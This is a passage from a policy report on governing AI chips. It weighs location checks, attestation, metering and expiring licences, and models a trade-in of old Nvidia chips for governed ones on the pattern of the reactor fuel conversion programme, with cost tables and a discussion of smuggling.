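Blackwell and newer chips therefore don't need to be exchanged to support a location check based on attestation. Owners of Hopper chips could run the timing software, but a checker would be less sure that nobody had tampered with the replies. This weaker assurance may be enough for a cloud company that wants to show its honesty, but not for a suspected smuggler. The case for replacement is strongest for Ampere and older chips, though they are also the least useful for advanced AI.

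Nearly every chip in use, including the newest, lacks expiring licences and metering that an owner can't edit. An update might add a basic licence check to recent chips, but how far anyone could trust it would depend on security features that the designers fixed years before. The guarantee processor needs extra hardware. If engineers could fit it to existing servers, as Petrie and Aarne propose, owners could keep their chips and have only the servers altered. Otherwise, owners would have to exchange their chips to get these functions, and no replacement is available yet.

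### The reactor programme's three tests

The reactor programme's tests for a fuel were whether it was qualified, commercially available and suitable. For a chip, "qualified" would mean that the mechanism had withstood serious attempts to defeat it and a regulator could rely on the evidence. "Suitable" would mean that it met the outside party's need without significantly harming the owner's work.

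| Mechanism | Qualified | Commercially available | Suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location by signal delay | Demonstrated, but no US standard yet | Yes, in Nvidia's free software, though its use of delay is poorly documented | Probably, for identifying a country |
| Attestation | In daily use by operators, but not yet a regulatory tool | Yes, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Probably, for checking identity and firmware |
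| Usage metering | No | Only as monitoring for the owner | Not for regulators, because the owner's server supplies the data |
| Expiring licences | No | No | Unknown, and dependent on a very reliable licensing service |

Qualification is the weakest part of the comparison. Before regulators approved silicide fuel, experimenters irradiated test plates far beyond normal use to find out at what point they failed. The equivalent for chips would be to pay skilled attackers to break the mechanisms and publish how much time and money they needed. Huizenga's text comes close to this by having Commerce estimate the cost of defeating the stronger mechanisms at scale. Commerce would also examine whether they slow chips down or introduce new security holes. But that assessment could come as late as two years after enactment, a year after the first mechanisms became compulsory.

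Chip mechanisms would also have to be requalified repeatedly, because attackers learn, and a mechanism that was secure in 2026 may not be in 2029. Reactor fuel did not have this problem, since uranium silicide behaves the same way every year and a test from 1987 still holds.

### What the mechanisms cost and why companies object

Few measurements exist of what these mechanisms cost or how much they slow chips down. Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence for free and describes its agent as small and unable to change anything on the server, but publishes no figure for any loss of speed. A location check should cost almost nothing, since it needs only an occasional short message. A guarantee processor would cost more, because somebody would have to design, make and power it.

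The official cost estimate for the Chip Security Act is also low. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the Commerce Department to need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff at an average of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million in total from 2026 to 2031. The office puts the cost of new duties on private companies below $214 million, the level at which the law treats such costs as significant. But this second estimate covers only the duty to hand over information, because conditions on an export licence do not count as duties under the relevant law. It therefore leaves out most of what exporters might spend on the mechanisms themselves.

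In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster recalled that Nvidia's own staff reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster is a sponsor of the bill, the staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Nvidia's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes his account easier to believe, but it does not show how well the tool would work against an owner trying to deceive it.

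Chip makers also worry about control. The CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia's position: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The group replies that the act forbids them, which slightly overstates the text. Under the text, nothing in the act may be read as directing Commerce to require a kill switch, a geographical lock or a mechanism that meaningfully weakens a chip's cybersecurity. A company could still build these, and a later Congress could still require them. Since one of the act's sponsors already plans a bill for licences to operate, buyers have some reason to see location checks as a first step.

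Foreign buyers may distrust even the mild mechanisms. Tom's Hardware reported that China's main cybersecurity regulator had summoned Nvidia over concerns about verification functions. Nvidia responds that customers install the agent themselves and can read its public source code. But they can't inspect the firmware and secret keys as easily. The amendment would partly address the fear of losing sales by letting Commerce waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, enough foreign chips without such mechanisms were on the market, and Commerce's other export powers had not dealt with the problem.

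Privacy is a more ordinary complaint. Readings on utilisation and faults go to a service that Nvidia runs, and a company that rents chips may not know that its cloud provider sends this data. *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten* (Seyfferth, 2026) advises German cloud customers on what to clarify with their providers. Location reveals little, since cloud companies usually advertise where their data centres are, but detailed usage data could reveal when a competitor was training a large model.

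### The size and age of the ungoverned stock

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. The world's data centres contain millions, so the great majority have no such mechanism, apart from any that companies such as Alphabet run for themselves. Computing power is a better measure of coverage than chip count, because a new chip does several times the work of an old one.

How quickly newer chips outweigh the old ones depends on how fast sales grow. If the computing power of the chips sold grows by a factor g each year and owners retire nothing, the chips sold more than T years ago make up this share of the total:

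share = 1 / g^T.

The table assumes g is 2.5, meaning the chips sold each year have 2.5 times the computing power of those sold the year before.

| Share of all AI computing power sold | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold before 2025 | 16% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| Chips sold before 2027 | 100% | 40% | 16% | 6% |

Nvidia began to ship Blackwell in quantity around the start of 2025, so the first row is a rough guide to the share of chips that can't be updated to support attested location checks. It leaves out Hopper chips sold after that date, which makes it too low, but includes old chips that owners have since scrapped, which makes it too high. It also treats other makers' chips as if they had aged and improved like Nvidia's. The share depends heavily on the assumed sales growth. At the end of 2026, it would be 25% if sales doubled each year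 and 11% if they tripled.

The second row is for metering and licences, which almost no chip sold so far has. At the assumed rate of growth, if chips with those functions went on sale at the start of 2027, ungoverned chips would make up 16% of the total at the end of 2028. A one-year delay would raise that share to 40% and make the ungoverned stock 2.5 times as large. HEU exports had peaked more than a decade before the conversion programme began, but sales of ungoverned chips are still rising.

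Old chips don't become less capable as their share falls. A data centre that bought 20,000 H100s in 2024 can train any model it could train then for as long as the machines last. Whether that is dangerous depends on how much computing a dangerous use requires, not on the old chips' share of the total. Similarly, 50 kg of weapon-grade uranium is enough for a gun-type bomb however much LEU there is elsewhere.

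## Whether owners would exchange ungoverned chips for governed ones

A government that wanted ungoverned chips out of use could offer their owners governed chips in exchange, much as the United States offered LEU for HEU. Nobody appears to have published a design for such a trade, although several proposals contain parts of one.

### Proposals that come close

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies from eight proposals for controlling AI chips by international agreement. Its lists include satellite surveillance and kill switches, but no buyback or trade-in. Only one of the eight proposals would gather existing chips into monitored buildings.

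The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to prevent superintelligent AI, has drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would give each country 120 days to find its chip clusters, register them and consolidate them in declared facilities. It would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre, but they would still own the chips and could use them remotely, according to the commentary in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article V*. These owners would give up possession and get supervised hosting, but no owner would receive a new chip.

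Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, come closest to suggesting a recall. They propose a census of existing chips, based on chip makers' records, and hope that owners would then send some chips back to have governance hardware added. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that governments could offer universities and small startups tax incentives or infrastructure support for putting their chips in large data centres. Alternatively, governments could provide public computing so cheap that these groups would not need their own chips.

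Two other proposals use access to new chips as the reward. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would let buyers in less trusted countries import extra chips, up to a limit of about 1,700, if those chips had a "High Security" certificate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would start with a chip registry, later require security features, and finally withhold the most advanced chips from countries that stayed out.

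None of these proposals requires owners to give up their old chips in order to receive governed ones. The steps, the owner's condition and the calculations that follow are therefore this report's own reasoning, modelled on the reactor programme, and no government has tried the steps.

### The steps of an exchange

The owner would first declare its chips, with their serial numbers, location and date of purchase, and the sponsor would compare the list with the maker's sales records. Only chips that the owner already held on some past date should qualify. Otherwise traders would buy old chips to exchange them, which would raise the price of the chips the sponsor was trying to collect.

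The two sides would then agree on a value. Used chips have a resale market, and SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reported a new one in July. But prices change quickly. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported in September that the hourly rent of an H100 had risen from $2.69 to $3.28 in a month. In October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that advertised rents were much higher than transaction prices, at $3.53. A sponsor would do better to publish a formula and a reference date than to bargain with each owner.

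Owners should receive the new chips before surrendering the old ones, because an owner with 1,000 idle H100s would lose about $79,000 a day at September's rent. The owner could install the new chips one rack at a time and hand over old ones as each rack came into service. Some owners would try to keep both sets, so a sponsor could hold back part of the payment until the last old chip arrived. If expiring licences existed, the sponsor could also give each new chip a one-month licence and renew it only after the owner surrendered the old chips.

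At the handover, an inspector would match the serial numbers, run a test program on a sample to catch broken or relabelled chips, and watch a contractor shred all the chips. MIRI's draft treaty forbids countries from destroying AI chips without oversight. Shredding wastes working chips, whereas the reactor programme could dilute HEU and sell it as LEU fuel. The nearest equivalent for chips would be to retrofit them or move them to a monitored site.

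Finally, the sponsor would check that the new chips were at the declared site with working governance mechanisms, and that the destruction record included every declared chip. It should count the exchange as complete only after these checks, whereas the reactor programme counted a conversion as complete at the first delivery.

### The owner's condition

An owner who is free to refuse will accept only if

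value of new chips − loss from being governed − cost of switching + payment ≥ value of keeping the old chips.

An owner who switches to governed chips may lose speed and customers who object to monitoring, and runs the risk that a fault or a later government shuts the chips down. Switching costs include installation, rewiring, cooling and moving software. The old chips are worth what they would earn in use or what they would sell for, whichever is more.

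Suppose an owner has 1,000 A100s and is offered B200s in exchange. The A100 is the main data-centre chip of Nvidia's Ampere generation, which went on sale in 2020, and the B200 is a Blackwell chip that supports attestation. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations a second for a common type of AI arithmetic and the B200 at about 2,250 trillion, so one B200 can do about as much of this arithmetic as 7.2 A100s. For comparison, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article II* rates the H100 at 990 trillion.

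*The market behind AI hardware*, from the AI chip marketplace Stoa, gives illustrative prices of $9,490 for an A100 and $43,860 for a B200. In an actual offer from October 2026, an IT vendor asked less for A100s, listing 9,600 used ones with 4,200 processors on eBay for $59.7 million, or about $6,200 per A100 with everything else included (Tom's Hardware, *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*).

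The table uses Stoa's prices. It also assumes that governance costs the owner 5% of the new chips' value and that the switch costs $1 million, or $5 million for the largest delivery because the site would need much more electricity. Both assumptions are guesses. B200s usually come in servers of eight, so the first two deliveries are whole servers.

| For 1,000 A100s | Equal computing power | Enough chips to satisfy the owner | One for one |
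|---|---|---|---|
| B200s delivered | 144 | 256 | 1,000 |
| Computing power compared with before | 1.04 times | 1.8 times | 7.2 times |
| Electricity for the chips (400 kW before) | 144 kW | 256 kW | 1,000 kW |
| Value of new chips | $6.3m | $11.2m | $43.9m |
| Loss from being governed | $0.3m | $0.6m | $2.2m |
| Cost of switching | $1.0m | $1.0m | $5.0m |
| Value of old chips | $9.5m | $9.5m | $9.5m |
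| Owner's result without a payment | $4.5m loss | $0.2m gain | $27.2m gain |

The owner would refuse an exchange for equal computing power without a payment of about $4.5 million. Old chips cost more than new ones for each unit of computing speed, partly because buyers also want other things from a chip. For example, how fast a chip runs a finished model often depends on how fast it can read its memory. By Nvidia's figures, a B200 reads its memory only about four times as fast as an A100, so matching 1,000 A100s on this measure would take about 250 B200s, which is close to the number that would satisfy the owner in the table.

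At the eBay price, the payment needed for equal computing power falls to about $1.2 million. Replacing H100s would cost a sponsor more. If H100s are valued at Stoa's price of $25,860 each, the owner of 1,000 would want 440 B200s plus about $8.5 million. Equal computing power also seems not quite enough, since at September's rents 440 B200s would have earned about 9% less per hour than 1,000 H100s.

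One-for-one replacement would be easy to explain but very generous. Exchanging 1,000 A100s for 1,000 B200s would raise the owner's computing power from the equivalent of 315 H100s to about 2,270. MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations. At 40% of their rated speed, the A100s would reach that limit in about three months and the B200s in 13 days. A location check would not stop the B200s from exceeding it.

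Either of the first two exchanges would cost a sponsor about $11 million, including the cash it would have to add to the first. The sponsor should prefer the first, because the owner would get money instead of 80% more computing power. Even so, exchanging 1,000 A100s would cost nearly as much as the Commerce Department's work under the whole Chip Security Act, which is estimated at $12 million.

### What carries over from the reactor programme

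The reactor programme gave operators several things in return for their HEU, and some of them would translate well.

| What reactor operators received | Nearest equivalent for chip owners | How the two differ |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel that did the same work | A chip about seven times as fast as an A100 | LEU at best matched HEU, while a new chip can improve the owner's business |
| Free safety analysis | Engineers to move software and rebuild racks | Data centres replace chips routinely and need no nuclear regulator's approval |
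| Fuel to match the life of the old core | Enough computing to match the life of the old chips | A chip's useful life depends on the market and is hard to predict |
| Removal of spent fuel | Removal of old chips | Spent fuel was expensive to get rid of, while old chips have a resale price |

The main advantage of exchanging chips over converting reactors is that owners would get faster chips. A site could replace 1,000 A100s with 400 B200s and nearly triple its computing power while its chips still drew 400 kW.

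But an owner who wants faster chips can buy them and keep the old ones. The sponsor's offer is attractive only if it costs less than buying the chips on the market, or if the owner can't get them any other way.

### Whether a supplier can withhold anything

A chip already in use is more like a reactor with a lifetime core than one that needs regular fuel deliveries. It needs electricity and occasional repairs, and owners can buy spares second-hand. Its maker will eventually stop updating the software, but the last version will keep working, even without an internet connection.

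The supplier's main leverage is over sales of the next generation of chips. A cloud company that competes on speed has to buy new chips every year or two, and a seller could refuse to supply it until it gave up its old ones. The American government has considered similar conditions. In March 2026, Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change* reported on a draft under which countries that wanted more than 200,000 advanced chips might have to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees. Surrendering old chips could have been one such guarantee. The government withdrew the draft before issuing it, according to Fudan University (2026).

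This leverage would work on companies that keep growing, as fuel deliveries did on the Petten reactor. A university that bought 500 A100s with a single grant and has no money for more would feel as little pressure as the operator of a reactor whose core never needs replacing.

CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, described chip licences that expire. An owner who exchanged an ungoverned chip for one with such a licence would need the issuer's permission to keep using it. Reactor operators did not face this problem, because a lifetime core of LEU left them as independent as before. The 5% in the worked example may be far too low for an owner who distrusts the issuer, and some foreign governments might refuse at any price.

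### Whether the rule could apply to everyone

Reactor operators wanted to know that their competitors would have to convert too. Exchanging chips should be easier in one respect, because a location check barely slows a cloud company's chips, whereas a reactor operator risked losing neutron flux, which its customers paid for. The cloud company would worry about losing customers who preferred a rival whose chips weren't monitored.

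Few companies make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all of the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory those processors need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. If those firms and their governments agreed, nearly every new AI chip could have a governance mechanism.

China, however, has its own chip makers and no reason to copy an American mechanism. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that no technical device could stop a country with its own chip industry from making ungoverned chips. Governments would have to keep renegotiating the limits. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, warns that broad restrictions on American chips increase demand for Chinese ones. A Malaysian cloud company that traded in its old Nvidia chips might then face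 a competitor renting out ungoverned Chinese ones.

Slower or scarcer Chinese chips would limit the damage for a while. But a rule that covered everyone would need an agreement between the United States and China, which would probably deal with new chips before old ones.

### Smugglers and covert users

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. The owners would have to admit that they hold smuggled chips before they could exchange them. An amnesty could remove the legal risk, but owners would still risk losing money. In November 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported prices of up to $3.4 million for a server, five to six times the American price. The same server with a mechanism that reported its location would be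 worth far less to a buyer who was not supposed to have it. To match that top price, a sponsor would have to add at least $2.7 million in cash for each server, and the payment would reward smuggling.

States with secret projects would also stay out of an exchange. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that governments expecting a ban on advanced AI development may stockpile chips beforehand, and that smuggled chips can lack the records an investigator would need to trace them. Announcing an exchange could set off some of this hoarding, since everyone would learn which chips were about to become scarce.

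Neither group would be easy to find. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably spot data centres of about 10 megawatts or more, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. The chips in a cluster of 1,000 A100s draw 0.4 megawatts, well below that threshold.

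The reactor programme worked by removing HEU from legitimate operators, which left less for thieves to steal. A chip exchange could likewise leave fewer chips to smuggle, because used chips have become part of the smuggling trade. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reported in June that servers with A100s had tripled in price in China, to as much as $82,000, as buyers bid for older hardware. Nobody can resell an A100 there once a sponsor has shredded it. The approach is still less promising for chips than for uranium, because legitimate institutions held nearly all of the civilian HEU, while smugglers and covert users already have many of the chips that worry governments most.

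### Whether old chips will retire first

If old chips wore out or became worthless within a few years, a government could wait instead of paying to exchange them. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), gives reasons to expect their value to fall quickly. A new generation now arrives every 12 to 18 months and lowers the price of earlier ones. New chips also do more work per watt, which makes old ones less attractive where electricity is scarce.

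In 2026, however, older chips have stayed in demand. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, the cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract in 2026 to rent out A100s into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. Its chief executive said prices for older generations were as high as they were years ago, or higher. Companies that can't get enough new chips rent old ones instead. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* adds that demand for freely downloadable models helps keep older chips useful. A glut of new chips could quickly reverse this, but if H100s also last nine years from launch, the oldest will be in use until 2031.

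An exchange would also take time to prepare. Scher and Thiergart estimated that adding a secure processor to existing servers would take one to three years, and that new chips with stronger security would take two to five years to develop and come into wide use. Meanwhile, the older chips' share of all AI computing power would keep shrinking. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) relies on this decline but acknowledges that older chips will keep running through a long transition.

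Old chips, unlike HEU, in effect become more capable as researchers find ways to train models with less computing, so the falling share does not settle the matter. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest rate, a cluster of 1,000 A100s could do three years from now what takes 27 times as much computing today, or about 8,500 H100s.

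Aarne and Petrie reply that the same improvements also help the developers with the most computing power, who would stay ahead of the owner of an old cluster and could use their models for defence. This is a reasonable answer if the danger comes from having the most capable models, but it is much weaker if a model becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability, because owners of old chips will eventually be able to build such a model however far ahead the leaders are.

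### Whether an exchange is worth the money

The best argument for an exchange is that both sides could gain. The owner gets faster chips that use less electricity for the same work, and the sponsor permanently removes old chips that it could otherwise govern only by monitoring them. Aarne and Petrie expect a census to be fairly easy because a few multinational companies hold the vast majority of AI chips. A sponsor could therefore cover most chips by negotiating with a few dozen owners, whereas the reactor programme had to deal with institutions in dozens of countries.

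Those owners' chips are also the easiest for a government to supervise in place. Inspectors and cameras would cost much less than $11,000 per A100, and MIRI's draft treaty would rely on such monitoring. Location software would be cheaper still. An exchange makes more sense where monitoring would have to last many years, or where an owner might sell the chips before inspectors returned.

New chips are also scarce. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the hourly rent of a B200 at $9.52 in late November. Each B200 used in an exchange can't go to a paying customer. A sponsor might get more for its money by helping manufacturers put better mechanisms into chips they are about to sell.

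The most serious objection is that the mechanism governing the new chips might fail. After a one-for-one exchange, a firmware flaw could leave the owner with 7.2 times the ungoverned computing power that the sponsor had paid to remove. If the exchange were instead limited to equal computing power, a failure would leave the owner with no more than before. A sponsor should also have skilled attackers test the mechanism before destroying any old chips.

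### Owners most likely to agree

An exchange suits companies that are already replacing their old chips, because they have no more use for them and lose only the resale price. One seller listed 9,600 A100s on eBay, where almost anyone could have bought them. Those chips have about as much computing power as 3,000 H100s, far above the limit of 16 H100s in MIRI's draft treaty. At $6,200 each, seven A100s are worth about as much as one B200, and their combined speed is nearly the same. A manufacturer could offer that rate as an ordinary trade-in, and a government could cover the cost of destroying chips that the manufacturer would otherwise resell.

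Universities and public laboratories are also good candidates. Many bought their chips with government grants, have little money for new ones and don't mind if someone can check where a computer is. They resemble the American universities that converted their reactors once the Energy Department paid. Some might prefer time on a shared public computer, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, so the sponsor wouldn't have to govern hundreds of small clusters.

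Cloud companies outside the United States are harder to persuade but have more to gain from a good record. A company in Malaysia or Singapore that wants the next generation of Nvidia chips could surrender its oldest ones to show that it isn't supplying the black market. Whether it would do so depends on how badly it needs American approval and whether its competitors have to surrender theirs too.
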